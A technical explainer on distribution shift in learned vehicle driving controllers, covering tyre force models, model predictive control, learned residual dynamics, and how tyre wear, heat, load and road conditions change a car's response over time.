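# Distribution shift in learned driving controllers as tyres, roads and vehicles slowly change

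## How a tyre makes force and what a driving controller learns

A learned driving controller is a program that steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle using a function fitted to recorded data. The data come from one or a few cars, on one set of tyres, on whatever surface was available to the engineers. Tyres then wear and heat up, passengers and cargo come and go, and wet roads dry. After enough of these changes, the function no longer describes how the vehicle behaves. Machine learning researchers call this mismatch between the data used to fit a function and the conditions of its use distribution shift.

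Much of the shift in a car is slow, tiny over the few seconds that a controller plans ahead but large over an hour's driving or the life of a tyre. Wearing out a set of tyres takes many thousands of kilometres, too many for a test day, so experimenters often swap the tyres or lower a friction value in a simulator, using a sudden change in place of the gradual one. Whether that substitution is fair depends on how tyres, cars and controllers work.

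### Slip angle, grip and saturation

A rolling tyre produces sideways force when it points in a different direction from its travel, and the angle between the two directions is the slip angle, α. *Race to Recovery* (Ilie, Cabral and Givigi, 2026) divides the relation between slip angle and sideways force into three regions. At small angles the force rises linearly, and the slope of that line is the cornering stiffness. The curve then bends over to a peak near the limit of friction. Beyond the peak the tyre is saturated and starts to slide, and turning the wheel further slightly reduces the force.

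The height of the peak depends on grip. The friction coefficient, μ, is the largest horizontal force a tyre can exert on a given surface, divided by the vertical load on it, F_z. The tyre's total horizontal force, braking and cornering combined, therefore cannot exceed μF_z. A tyre that uses 60% of this limit for braking can still use 80% for cornering, because the two forces act at right angles and combine by Pythagoras' theorem. Djeumou, Goh and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Drifting with 3 Minutes of Data via Learned Tire Models*, point out that μF_z is hard to know precisely even on a well-instrumented car. It varies with the surface and the tyre's orientation, and the load on each tyre shifts whenever the car brakes or leans.

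For calculation, engineers need the curve as an equation. The usual choice is the Magic Formula of the Dutch engineer Hans Pacejka, which fits measured tyres well without any derivation from physics. Its simplified form is

F = D sin(C arctan(B α))

A sine never exceeds 1, so D is the peak force, μF_z. C sets the shape of the curve and B stretches or squeezes it along the slip axis. When α is small, the arctangent and the sine both nearly equal their arguments, so F ≈ BCD α and the product BCD is the cornering stiffness. *Bayesian Optimization-based Tire Parameter and Uncertainty Estimation for Real-World Data* (2025) gives the formula's recommended values: C is 1.3 for sideways force, and D per unit of load is between 0.7 and 1.3 on dry road, or up to 2 for racing tyres.

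A tyre that carries 4,000 N with μ = 0.9 has D = 3,600 N. If C = 1.3 and B = 20 per radian, one degree of slip produces about 1,520 N and four degrees produce about 3,400 N. The force peaks at roughly 7.5 degrees, so the last three and a half degrees add only about 200 N.

Aertssen, van Alen and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Horizon Position Accuracy of Single-Track Models*, measured the tyres of a Nissan Leaf on a test rig at Eindhoven University of Technology, holding each at a fixed slip angle under three loads. In their fit for the front tyre, μ falls from about 1.05 at 3,300 N to 0.99 at 5,200 N, so peak force rises less than proportionally with load. To match the car's actual response, they had to scale the front tyre's initial slope down to 42% of the rig value, because the fitted value also includes the effect of flex in the steering and suspension. A cornering stiffness estimated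 from driving data therefore depends on the steering and suspension as well as the tyre.

In the simplified version of the formula, with B and C fixed, a loss of grip lowers both the initial slope and the peak. The fuller version sets them separately, so the peak can drop while the slope stays the same. A controller that has only operated at small slip angles may then have very little evidence that grip has fallen.

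### From tyre forces to the motion of the car

A car has four tyres, but most controllers make do with two. The single-track model, also known as the bicycle model, merges the left and right tyres of each axle into one tyre on the car's centreline. What remains is a rigid body that moves forward at speed v_x, slides sideways at speed v_y and turns at yaw rate r. Its velocity equations are Newton's laws for those three motions:

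m (dv_x/dt − v_y r) = F_xr + F_xf cos δ − F_yf sin δ − F_drag

m (dv_y/dt + v_x r) = F_yr + F_yf cos δ + F_xf sin δ

I dr/dt = l_f (F_yf cos δ + F_xf sin δ) − l_r F_yr

Here m is the mass, I the resistance to turning, δ the steering angle, and l_f and l_r the distances from the centre of gravity to the front and rear axles. F_x is a force along a tyre and F_y a force across it, and the subscripts f and r mean front and rear. The terms v_y r and v_x r appear because the equations use axes that turn with the car. In the third equation, the front tyre's sideways force turns the car into the bend and the rear tyre's sideways force resists the turn.

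The sideways forces come from the tyre curve, and the slip angles that go into it come from the motion itself:

α_f = δ − arctan((v_y + l_f r) / v_x)

α_r = arctan((l_r r − v_y) / v_x)

The calculation runs in a loop. Speeds and steering determine the slip angles, the tyre curve converts slip angles to forces, and the forces produce accelerations that change the speeds a fraction of a second later. An error in the tyre curve makes the forces wrong and then affects every later step.

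*SPLIT*, a Tsinghua University study (Li, Huang and Li, 2026), treats mass, geometry and turning inertia as constants to calibrate once, and tyre forces as the part that departs from the model as road conditions, temperature and wear change. This division is sensible for its test vehicle, an electric chassis, but less reliable for a taxi or truck, where the payload moves the centre of gravity, as Aertssen and colleagues note.

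### A bend taken at the old speed

On a flat bend of radius R, a car at speed v needs a sideways force of m v²/R to stay on its line, and the tyres can supply at most μ m g, where g is the acceleration of gravity. Setting the two equal gives the fastest possible speed:

v = sqrt(μ g R)

For R = 50 m and μ = 0.9 this is 21.0 m/s, about 76 km/h. If μ falls to 0.7, it is 18.5 m/s. The speed falls by only 12% when grip falls by 22%, because it depends on the square root of μ. A car that still arrives at 21.0 m/s, because its plan was made for μ = 0.9, needs 8.8 m/s² of sideways acceleration and can get only 6.9. The plan requires 29% more force than the tyres can supply. The tightest circle the car can now follow at that speed has a radius of 64 m, so it runs wide. UCF's *Centripetal Force*, a chapter of a university physics text, likewise says that a car with too little friction follows a larger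 curve and then leaves the road.

Mass cancels in this calculation, as the same text notes, because friction is assumed to be proportional to load. The Eindhoven measurements show that this assumption is nearly, but not exactly, true.

At 12 m/s the same bend requires under 3 m/s², which both sets of tyres can easily provide, so the wrong value of μ does no visible harm. This is much of why slow changes in grip are difficult to deal with, since the error can go unnoticed for months until the car has to swerve.

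### One cycle of model predictive control

A dynamics model predicts the car's next state from its present state and the steering, drive and brake commands. Model predictive control, or MPC, uses these predictions to choose the commands. In each cycle, sensors measure the present state and an optimiser searches for a good short sequence of future commands. For each candidate sequence, it runs the dynamics model one step forward, feeds the result back in, and repeats this to the end of the planning horizon. In the simulations of Li and colleagues, the horizon is 80 steps of 50 milliseconds, or four seconds of driving. A typical cost function adds up the predicted departures from the desired path and speed, with a penalty for harsh commands, while constraints exclude sequences that would take the car off the road or overload the tyres. The controller applies only the first command of the best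 sequence, then measures the state again and plans a new sequence.

Between one measurement and the next command, the controller relies entirely on its model. Suppose the model uses μ = 0.9, the road's actual μ is 0.7, and the car approaches the 50 m bend at 21.0 m/s. The model predicts that the car will stay on the road, so the controller does not brake. In the bend the car begins to slide outwards, and the next measurement records it. The optimiser now plans from the correct position but with the same incorrect tyre curve, so it will probably steer more, but steering more reduces the force when the tyres are past their peak. With the right μ in the model, the controller could have slowed the car enough with about 7 m of full braking on the straight. Once the car is in the bend, cornering has already used up the friction needed for braking.

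Frequent replanning absorbs small errors, which is why MPC works with imperfect models. Aertssen and colleagues measured these errors by driving their Leaf round a circle of about 23 m radius at 6 m/s² of sideways acceleration and comparing its path with five-second predictions. A model without tyre slip had an average sideways error of 2.9 m. A single-track model with a linear tyre model reduced the error to 0.46 m, but using the Magic Formula instead gave a surprisingly larger error of 0.67 m. They explain this partly by the friction level in the more detailed model, which came from the test rig and may not have been that of the road, so added detail helps only if its parameters are kept up to date.

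Correcting the dynamics model may not be enough either. Many controllers follow reference speeds computed in advance, and *Adaptive Planning and Control with Time-Varying Tire Models for Autonomous Racing* (Kalaria, Lin and Dolan, 2023) stresses that these must also be lowered when friction falls. Otherwise, even a controller with an accurate model will be trying to follow speeds that the tyres can't support.

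### Where learning enters

A neural network can serve as the whole dynamics model. Engineers record many transitions (state, command, next state) and adjust the network's weights until its predictions match the recorded next states. Alternatively, they can keep a physical model and train the network to predict only that model's error. *Benchmarking Empirical and Learning-Based Approaches for Feedforward Steering Control in Autonomous Racing* (2026) lists these as the two ways researchers have put neural vehicle models into MPC. A network on its own can capture effects that nobody has written an equation for, but Li and colleagues argue that its outputs are hard to interpret and unreliable in conditions absent from its data. It also has no single parameter like D that engineers can lower when the road gets wet, because what it has learned about grip is spread over all its weights.

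A middle course is to keep Newton's equations and learn only the tyre model. Djeumou and colleagues did this on a modified full-size Toyota Supra, with a neural tyre model built so that its force curve rises, peaks and declines. When they substituted it for the tyre equation in an existing MPC, the car followed its drifting trajectories about four times more accurately. They then fitted different tyres, drove by hand for three minutes, retrained the model in a few seconds and had the car drift in figures of eight. The learned model did about as well as before, while the old equation did worse. Three minutes of data can therefore be enough to learn a new tyre curve, at least when the driving is violent enough to cover the whole curve. However, the tyres were swapped and the model retrained between runs, so the experiment did not test adaptation to gradual wear.

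The physical model in the other arrangement is the nominal model, f, and the learned correction is the residual model, g:

next state = f(state, command) + g(features)

Training fits g to the difference between what the car did and what the nominal model f predicted, so how much g has to learn depends on f. Kalaria and colleagues use a nominal model with no tyre slip, so their small networks have to learn the entire front and rear tyre curves. They tested the scheme only in simulators, where they lowered the friction coefficient during the run to represent wear. Li and colleagues start from a Magic Formula tyre model and correct only its errors, using the two slip angles and the motor torque as features. On a 579 m concrete track, their real vehicle cut its lap time from 60.12 s with the nominal model to 55.72 s after ten laps of learning, and its peak sideways acceleration rose from 0.68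 g to 0.80 g. But the tyre parameters came from separate tests and did not suit that surface to begin with, so the residual model mostly corrected a fixed error. The experiment did not test how well it would follow an error that changes over time.

Their residual model is a Gaussian process (GP), a regression method that gives each prediction a mean and a variance. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, review its use in control. The user chooses a kernel, k(z, z′), a function that says how closely the unknown values at two inputs should agree; commonly it is a bell curve in the distance between them. Given stored inputs Z with measured values Y and noise variance σ², the prediction at a new input z is

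mean = k(z, Z) [K + σ²I]⁻¹ Y

variance = k(z, z) − k(z, Z) [K + σ²I]⁻¹ k(Z, z)

where K holds the kernel values between all pairs of stored inputs and I is the identity matrix. With one stored point, k(z, z) = 1 and σ² = 0.1, the mean at that very input is 0.91 times the measured value and the variance is 0.09. Far away the mean returns to zero and the variance to 1, so the correction fades out and the nominal model takes over, with a warning attached. That is an attractive property for a car. There is a catch in the second formula, however: Y does not appear in it. Once the kernel's settings are fixed, the variance depends on *where* the data lie and not on whether they still hold. After a loss of grip, old measurements at familiar slip angles keep the variance small around a mean that has become wrong.

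Learning can also produce a policy, a function that maps observations directly to commands without an explicit model or an optimiser. Ilie and colleagues trained one in a simulator by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward), first to race and then to recover from skids. From 294 simulated loss-of-control states, it improved recovery by 186.8% over a standard path-tracking controller, and it also beat a nonlinear MPC. On a physical car at one-tenth scale, it recovered half the time from a hard starting state from which the path tracker never recovered. Such a policy depends on the simulator's tyre curve only through training, so nobody can replace μ in it afterwards.

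*Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) distinguishes policies that output steering, throttle and brake from those that output waypoints, the positions the car should pass through next. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trace the field's movement from early camera-to-steering networks towards planned trajectories. When a policy outputs waypoints, a separate controller has to produce the motion, and the effects of worn tyres first appear as errors in its tracking. The policy can still be at fault if it keeps spacing waypoints round the 50 m bend for a speed of 21 m/s.

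## What changes in tyres, roads and vehicles, by how much and how fast

A car that could take the 50 m bend at 21 m/s on new tyres may run wide there a year later, or an hour later if it rains. The changes that make a controller's model out of date happen at very different speeds. Rubber hardens over years, a tyre warms up in minutes, and driving onto a patch of ice changes the grip in a tenth of a second.

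### How fast tread wears

A new car tyre has about 8 mm of tread, and European law requires at least 1.6 mm. *Tire Wear, Tread Depth Reduction, and Service Life* (2025), a review from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calculates from road measurements that front tyres lose 1 to 1.2 mm per 10,000 km and rear tyres 0.5 to 0.6 mm. A typical tyre lasts about 40,000 km. The cars in these studies had front-wheel drive, so their front tyres steered and drove the car as well as braking it. On such a car, the difference in tread depth between the front and rear tyres gradually grows, which alters the balance of forces in the single-track model.

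At 100 km/h, a car covers 111 m in a four-second planning horizon, and its front tyres lose about 12 nanometres of tread. Over a 500 km day they lose 0.05 mm, which is half the error of an ordinary tread gauge. Researchers have run a day-long field test with a small autonomous car, but a day is far too short to show normal tread wear.

The rate depends heavily on how the car is driven. Radrizzani, Panzani and Savaresi give a simple account of why in *A tyre wear modelling approach for vehicle dynamics simulation* (2023). A cornering tyre slides slightly as it rolls. Its sideways force is roughly C_α α, where C_α is the cornering stiffness, and its sideways sliding speed is roughly v α. Multiplying them gives the power lost to friction, W, and the rate of wear follows from that:

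W ≈ C_α v α²

mass lost per second, per unit of contact area = K₁ (W / a_c)^K₂

Here a_c is the contact area, and K₁ and K₂ are constants of the tyre. With K₂ = 1.5, the value used to simulate a fast-wearing tyre, doubling the slip angle quadruples W and makes the tyre wear eight times as fast. Road data show the same tendency, but weaker. The Joint Research Centre's review mentions two routes whose wear rates differed by a factor of 1.6, with the higher rate on the hillier, more winding road, which also had the rougher surface.

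### Worn tyres on wet roads

Tread grooves carry water away, so wear does the most harm on wet roads. *Tread Lightly* (2018), from the American motoring organisation AAA, compares new all-season tyres with tyres worn to a tread depth of 3.2 mm. On wet pavement at highway speed, the worn tyres took 43% further to stop. AAA's *Tire Study Report* gives increases of 42% for a Toyota Camry and 44% for a Ford F-150 pickup, and their maximum sideways acceleration in the wet fell by 33% and 28% respectively.

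A stop that is 43% longer means 30% less braking force on average. The loss was probably greater at high speed. If the braking force had been constant, a car braking from 60 mph on worn tyres would still have been doing 33 mph where the car on new tyres stopped. AAA gives 37 to 39 mph, so the worn tyres must have braked worst at the start, when the car was fastest and the water had least time to escape. A single value of μ for worn tyres on a wet road would therefore be wrong for most of the stop.

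The German inspection company DEKRA found a smaller loss in braking. In its track tests, which Gaul describes in *Tires*, cars on 2 to 3 mm of tread needed 16 to 18% more distance to stop from 100 km/h in the wet. Their maximum speed on a wet circle was 10 to 18% lower. That speed is proportional to the square root of μ, so grip was 19 to 33% lower, in line with AAA's cornering result.

Water depth may explain part of the disagreement about braking. Frédéric Biesse, a tyre engineer at Michelin, says in Vehicle Dynamics International's *Michelin on the behavior of worn tires* that the standard wet-braking test uses 1 mm of standing water, a depth found on German roads less than 1% of the time. In the laboratory tests of *Friction, Tread Depth and Water* (2013), tyres with less than about 3 mm of tread had significantly less cornering friction at highway speed than tyres with more. Much of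 the loss from wear therefore comes late in a tyre's life.

The effect of tyre wear also stays hidden until the weather changes. Tyres can wear down gradually through a dry summer without any sign of trouble, and then in the first heavy rain the controller can suddenly have a third less cornering grip than it would on new tyres.

### Worn tyres on dry roads

Wear does not lower grip everywhere, although some control models assume that it does. Radrizzani and colleagues multiply both the peak force and the cornering stiffness by the fraction of the tyre's original mass that remains. The Joint Research Centre estimates that a car tyre loses about 250 g per millimetre of tread, which comes to 1.6 kg by the time the tread reaches the legal limit. For a tyre that weighed 9 kg when new, that loss lowers both quantities by 18% in the model.

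They offer this rule as a heuristic because they lacked data at different levels of wear, and they base it on tests of an SUV tyre by Wright, Botha and Els (2019), in *Effects of age and wear on the stiffness and friction properties*. Those tests give the rule little support on stiffness, because Wright and colleagues concluded that age and wear changed the tyre's stiffness too little to justify a new tyre model. Wear did change the tyre's friction in the rolling direction, by about 10%.

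Other measurements show cornering stiffness rising as tyres wear. The rubber blocks of the tread lean over when the tyre corners, and shorter blocks lean less. *Pneumatic Tire*, a handbook published by the US road-safety agency, reports that one truck tyre's cornering stiffness rose by 48% as its tread wore from 15 mm to 3.75 mm. Car tyres start with about half as much tread, so their stiffness probably rises less.

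The evidence on how wear affects dry peak grip is mixed. Leo, Pagliara and Pezzola (2020), in *Tire wear affecting motorcycle dynamic*, tested motorcycle tyres on a rig at several stages of wear and found that maximum friction and stiffness in the rolling direction both increased with wear. In braking tests from 85 km/h on dry tarmac, the motorcycle stopped sooner on worn tyres. Biesse puts the improvement in dry grip at 5 to 10%, but this figure comes from a manufacturer that wants drivers to use tyres down to the legal limit. In DEKRA's tests, however, cars with worn tyres needed 2.4 to 8.5% more distance to stop on a dry road, and tread depth made little difference to dry cornering. Metz (2010), in *Force and Moment Characteristics*, found that a tyre worn mainly on its inside shoulder was better than a new one in some respects on dry roads.

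Dry stiffness tends to rise as a tyre wears, so a worn tyre may react more sharply to small steering movements on a dry road. Dry peak grip can move about 10% either way, and wet grip falls by much more. A controller that judged grip by stiffness could rate a worn tyre above a new one despite its lower wet grip.

### The same steering input, with a different result

An increase in grip can be dangerous too. In *Technical Analysis of Severe Cornering Induced Tire Wear on Vehicle Limit Handling*, Tandy, Coleman and Pascarella (2018) used a steering robot to repeat the same violent manoeuvre on one set of tyres. All the wheels stayed on the ground in the first runs, but as the tyres' shoulders wore away, vehicles tipped hard onto their outriggers, the side supports that stop a test vehicle from rolling over.

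A rough calculation shows how a better tyre can cause this. A rigid vehicle with track width t and a centre of gravity at height h begins to tip when its sideways acceleration exceeds

g t / (2h)

For a vehicle with track width t = 1.6 m and centre-of-mass height h = 0.75 m, the rollover threshold is 1.07 g. A vehicle that slides before reaching that acceleration at μ = 1.0 tips at μ = 1.1. An earlier rig study, *Effect of Tire Wear on Tire Force and Moment Characteristics*, found that tyres can change in this direction, as their capacity for sideways force rose significantly over repeated simulated limit manoeuvres.

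Tandy and colleagues also tested one vehicle configuration on tyres that had done 16,000 km of normal driving, and these tyres did not show the change. A series of extreme manoeuvres is therefore a poor way to reproduce the effects of normal driving on a tyre.

Much of the evidence on wear comes from tyres that were not worn down in normal use. AAA used artificially worn tyres. DEKRA had a retreading company grind down new ones, and its tyre expert expects old tyres to perform worse because their rubber has hardened. Wright and colleagues wore their tyre down quickly on coarse concrete, and the uneven wear affected their results.

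In *A Study of Tire Grip Performance Evolution*, Kim and Saito (2026) compared artificial and real wear. They prepared new, half-worn and end-of-life tyres and added tyres that drivers had worn out on the road. They measured dry grip on an indoor belt machine, wet grip with a trailer and snow grip with a special truck. Grip changed with wear on these surfaces, and the artificially worn tyres differed from the naturally worn ones, particularly on snow. Experimenters who use shaved tyres to represent two years of driving should therefore be most cautious about results on snow.

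### Heat, pressure and age

A tyre's temperature can change within a single drive. Radrizzani and colleagues describe it with one equation:

dT/dt = α₀ W − α_amb (T − T_amb) − α_road (T − T_road)

The first term is heating by friction, and the other two are cooling by the air and the road. If the driving stays the same, the temperature approaches a steady value with a time constant of 1/(α_amb + α_road), usually some minutes. The weather shifts the steady temperature. *Pneumatic Tire* notes that a given kind of driving warms a tyre by roughly the same amount whatever its starting temperature, so a tyre that starts 25 degrees colder stays about 25 degrees colder. Warmth softens the tyre's structure and lowers its cornering stiffness.

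*From Temperature to Wear* (Aratri, Romagnuolo and colleagues, 2025) estimates the combined effects of tyre temperature and wear by simulating cornering tests with 15 combinations of the two, using validated models of a passenger car, a sports car and a formula racing car. The racing car's slick tyres, which have no tread pattern, deviated from their nominal values by about 10% in grip and 35% in cornering stiffness. Ordinary car tyres showed only limited sensitivity. Temperature had more effect than wear on how quickly the cars responded to steering, changing response times by up to 10% in either direction.

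Front wear made the cars turn less for a given steering angle, and rear wear made them less stable. In the sports car, rear wear raised the peak sideslip angle, the angle between where the car points and where it travels, by 25%. These results suggest that wear weakened the simulated tyres, whereas it stiffened the truck tyre on dry ground. The 25% figure therefore depends on a tyre model whose direction of change may be wrong for some tyres. The difference between slicks and ordinary tyres also matters when interpreting the research, because many learned controllers have been tested on race cars, where heat and wear probably cause larger and faster changes than in a family car on a dry road.

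Warming a tyre from 20 to 50 °C also raises its pressure, from 2.5 bar to almost 2.9 bar by the gas law. According to *Pneumatic Tire*, cornering stiffness first rises with pressure and then falls, because a harder tyre has a stiffer structure but puts less rubber on the road. The same pressure increase can therefore raise cornering stiffness in one tyre and lower it in another.

Low tyre pressure is also easy to mistake for wear when steering torque is the only measurement. When Leo and colleagues tested a motorcycle on a circle of 45 m radius, the steering torque was about 10 Nm on new tyres and 15 Nm on worn ones. Lowering the pressure in the new tyres from 2.5 to 2.0 bar also raised the torque to about 15 Nm.

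Ageing takes years and continues even on a shelf, as new chemical links form between the rubber's molecules and stiffen it. *Pneumatic Tire* gives a rule for temperatures below about 70 °C:

rate at T₂ = rate at T₁ × 2^(0.1 (T₂ − T₁))

The rate at which a tyre ages doubles with every 10 °C rise in temperature, so a year at 30 °C ages it as much as four years at 10 °C. *Tyre ageing*, a British study prompted by concern about old tyres on heavy vehicles, found that rubber becomes stiffer and less elastic with age.

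Hard cornering temporarily has the opposite effect. In experiments that *Pneumatic Tire* describes, rolling tyres at large slip angles lowered their cornering stiffness, which then recovered over days. A slip angle of one degree did not lower it. New tyres also need some driving before their performance settles. ASTM (2025), the American standards body, reports that 200 miles of driving stabilised the performance of a reference tyre for snow tests.

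In normal use these effects may largely cancel, so a car's cornering behaviour on dry roads may drift less than any one of them would cause alone. The handbook mentions a small experiment in which tyres showed no appreciable change in sideways force over thousands of kilometres of highway driving, apparently because ageing, wear and breaking-in offset one another. Tandy and colleagues' results for 16,000 km tyres are consistent with such cancellation.

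### Load and steering

Load changes in minutes, while the car is parked, and then stays nearly constant for the trip. Four passengers with luggage might add 375 kg to a 1,500 kg car, so that the same braking force produces 20% less deceleration. But the friction coefficient hardly changes, as the Eindhoven measurements showed. Load varies more in trucks, because their payload can exceed their empty weight. *Measurement of Radial Truck Tire Dry Cornering Characteristics* (1991) found that the cornering behaviour of truck tyres depends strongly on load.

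Wear in the steering and suspension is harder to quantify. The Joint Research Centre's review cites a study of misaligned wheels in which tyres lost around 3 mm per 10,000 km, nearly three times the usual rate for front tyres. Misalignment also affects the controller directly. A tyre that gives 1,520 N per degree of slip, like the one in the earlier example, produces about 300 N of unwanted force if it points 0.2 degrees away from the commanded direction. The misalignment may grow gradually as joints wear, or appear suddenly when the car hits a kerb.

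### Roads, weather and new tyres

Pavement grip also changes, because it depends partly on a fine, sandpaper-like roughness that traffic polishes and weather alters. *Pneumatic Tire* shows the friction of one outdoor test surface varying from day to day, season to season and year to year. Even indoor surfaces are hard to keep constant. In one laboratory's braking tests on sandpaper, the friction coefficient of a sliding control tyre averaged 0.57 but ranged from 0.49 to 0.64 over parts of two autumns.

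Snow and ice reduce both the peak force and the initial slope of the tyre curve. According to the handbook, scaling a dry-road curve by one factor does not represent this properly, so a controller that only lowers D in the Magic Formula would still use a curve with the wrong shape. Ice is most slippery near its melting point, and friction can be high below about −10 °C.

The surface under a car can change very quickly. At 100 km/h, the front tyres of a car with a 2.7 m wheelbase reach ice a tenth of a second before the rear tyres. This change comes from moving to a different place, so the car responds as before once it is back on dry asphalt. Rain changes the response on the same stretch of road, sometimes within minutes, and drying reverses the change more gradually. Tyre wear reverses only when someone fits new tyres.

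Fitting new tyres can change wet grip more than years of wear. WhatTyre's *ADAC rates 11 tyres as good in 2025 summer test* describes wet braking tests by the German motoring club ADAC, in which a VW Golf stopped from 80 km/h in about 28 m on the best tyres and 45 m on the worst. The average decelerations were 8.8 and 5.5 m/s² respectively. An owner who replaces worn tyres with a different model could therefore gain or lose a good deal of wet grip in an hour. Biesse adds that a tyre's wet grip when new does not predict its wet grip when worn, so a controller cannot rely on the next set losing grip in the same way as the last.

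Sorted by kind, the main changes are:

| What changes | Size | Timescale | Source and type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow drift** | | | |
| Tread depth | Front 1–1.2 mm, rear 0.5–0.6 mm per 10,000 km | About 40,000 km per tyre | *Tire Wear, Tread Depth Reduction, and Service Life*; measured |
| Wet stopping distance at 3.2 mm of tread | 42–44% longer | Most of a tyre's life, but felt only in rain | AAA; measured, artificial wear |
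| Wet cornering speed at 2–3 mm of tread | 10–18% lower | Most of a tyre's life, but felt only in rain | Gaul; measured, artificial wear |
| Dry cornering stiffness of a truck tyre | 48% higher after 75% of the tread has gone | Most of a tyre's life | *Pneumatic Tire*; measured |
| Hardening of rubber | Rate doubles with every 10 °C | Years | *Pneumatic Tire*; measured |
| Tyre temperature | Steering response times up to 10% shorter or longer | Minutes | Aratri and colleagues; simulated |
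| Heat and wear in slick tyres | Grip about 10%, cornering stiffness about 35% from nominal | Within a race | Aratri and colleagues; simulated |
| Shoulder wear from extreme cornering | From no wheel lift to tipping | A series of test runs | Tandy and colleagues; measured |
| **Sudden change** | | | |
| Load on a tyre | μ about 6% lower with 58% more load | Minutes, while parked | Aertssen and colleagues; measured |
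| Different model of tyre | Wet stop from 80 km/h in 28 m or 45 m | About an hour | WhatTyre; measured |
| **Change between places** | | | |
| Dry road to snow or ice | Large fall in both stiffness and peak force | A tenth of a second at 100 km/h | *Pneumatic Tire*; measured, timescale calculated |

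## What distribution shift means for a car

The table sorts changes by how fast they happen. For a learned model, the kind of change also matters. The car may get into situations that were rare in the training data, or it may respond differently in situations that were common. Either can happen slowly or suddenly, and the two need different remedies.

### Situations and responses

Let x be the car's state together with the command, and y the car's response. Williams, Goldfain and colleagues (2019), in *Locally Weighted Regression Pseudo-Rehearsal for Online Learning of Vehicle Dynamics*, trained a neural network to predict the motion of a one-fifth-scale car. Their x consists of roll angle, forward speed, sideways speed, yaw rate, steering and throttle, and their y is the rate at which the first four of these change. The training data are samples from a joint distribution with two factors:

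p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x)

The first factor is how often each combination of state and command occurs. The second is the spread of responses to one such combination, caused by bumps, gusts, sensor noise and everything else that x leaves out.

Covariate shift changes p(x) but not p(y | x), as when a car whose controller was trained only on town streets joins a motorway. Concept drift changes p(y | x), as when friction falls. At a slip angle of four degrees, the tyre in the earlier example produces about 3,400 N when μ is 0.9, but only 2,640 N if μ falls to 0.7 and the curve keeps its shape.

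Researchers do not agree on these names. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, count any change in p(x, y) as concept drift, and so does a later review, *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses the term concept shift only for a change in the response alone. The narrow meaning is more useful for a car because it determines what to do with old data. After covariate shift, the old measurements are still correct, but the model needs additional measurements from the new situations. After concept drift in this narrow sense, some of the old measurements are wrong and the model has to replace them. Williams and colleagues point out that a car faces both, so a rule that always keeps or always discards old data will be wrong part of the time.

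Whether a change counts as concept drift also depends on what x contains. Suppose a worn joint leaves the front wheels pointing slightly to the left of the commanded angle. If x contains the commanded angle, this is concept drift, because the same command now produces a different motion. If x contains the measured wheel angle, it is not concept drift, because the car still responds to each angle as before.

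*Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving via Real-Time Recurrent RL* (2026) reports tests in a simulated racing game with a much larger steering error, a sudden offset of 0.2 radians (11 degrees). One policy's average reward fell from 181 to −290 and recovered only to −116 after further training. Another's fell from −230 to −423, then rose to 143. Most of the standard deviations were in the hundreds, so the policies can't be compared reliably by their averages. A sudden 11-degree offset is also a poor model of a joint that wears over years.

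### Conditions that nobody measured

Let θ stand for the hidden conditions, such as grip, load and tyre temperature. The response that a model learns without knowing θ is an average over them:

p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | x) dθ

Physics determines p(y | x, θ), the distribution of the car's response y to a state and command x under condition θ. The weights, p(θ | x), are how often each condition accompanied that state and command in the data. If the mix of conditions changes, p(y | x) changes too, even though the car still responds the same way under each condition.

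Suppose 90% of the recorded four-degree slips happened at μ = 0.9 and the rest at μ = 0.7. The average force is then about 3,320 N, and a model trained on these data will predict roughly that. In a wetter season with equal numbers of each, the average is 3,020 N, which looks like concept drift. Adding μ to the inputs removes the drift, because the model then has two fixed responses to learn, 3,400 N and 2,640 N. The season has changed only how often each occurs, which is a covariate shift in the pair (x, θ).

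*Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (2020) makes the same argument with a medical example. A model that predicts heart disease from features such as obesity fails on recent smokers, but its predictions can stay accurate for them if the data also record who smoked. This works only if smoking is the one unmeasured variable that changed. The corresponding condition is hard to meet for a car because wear and heat can alter a tyre's stiffness and peak force separately, so measuring μ alone would leave some of the drift unexplained. Even an accurate measurement helps little if its value is outside the training range, because a model trained at μ between 0.7 and 0.9 still has to extrapolate at 0.3.

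The weights in the integral depend on x because drivers adjust to conditions. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) shows that a change in a hidden variable that affects both the inputs and the outcome can shift p(x) and p(y | x) together. In the paper's synthetic example, y rises with x in every environment, but a regression on the pooled data gives a negative slope.

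Stopping distances could produce the same reversal. A car braking fully from 25 m/s on a dry road with μ = 0.9 stops in 35 m. A cautious driver on ice, with μ = 0.1, needs 51 m to stop from 10 m/s. In a data set made of such stops, slower cars need more distance to stop, although on either surface a slower car needs less. Reddy and colleagues recovered the right direction of the trend by adding summary statistics of each environment to the regression's inputs, and improved the result further by adding a variable related to the hidden one. In a car, that variable might be tyre age or a rain sensor's reading.

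*Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2013) applies the idea to sequences of decisions. The next state depends on the present state, the action and a hidden θ that stays constant throughout the task. *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (2025) uses a generalised version, in which a single transition function also takes a representation of the hidden factors as input. A constant θ is a good assumption for tread over one planning horizon and for cargo during a trip. It is less accurate for tyre temperature and fails for the road surface.

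### Months of straight motorway

The definitions are hard to apply when a car's tyres wear out on straight motorways. Suppose wear has lowered wet grip from 0.9 to 0.7 and left the cornering stiffness unchanged. At a slip angle of 0.2 degrees, typical of gentle lane-keeping, the sideways force changes by less than 1 N. At four degrees it falls by about 650 N, but the car has not reached four degrees for months. Webb and colleagues call a change that affects only some inputs subconcept drift.

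Whether anyone can measure such drift is a separate problem. Earlier theory defines its size as the average gap between the old response function f_S and the new one f_T:

average of |f_S(x) − f_T(x)|

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) proves that this average is ill-defined when one data set has no examples where the other does. The motorway data do not constrain f_T at four degrees at all, so an average over the old inputs could take almost any value.

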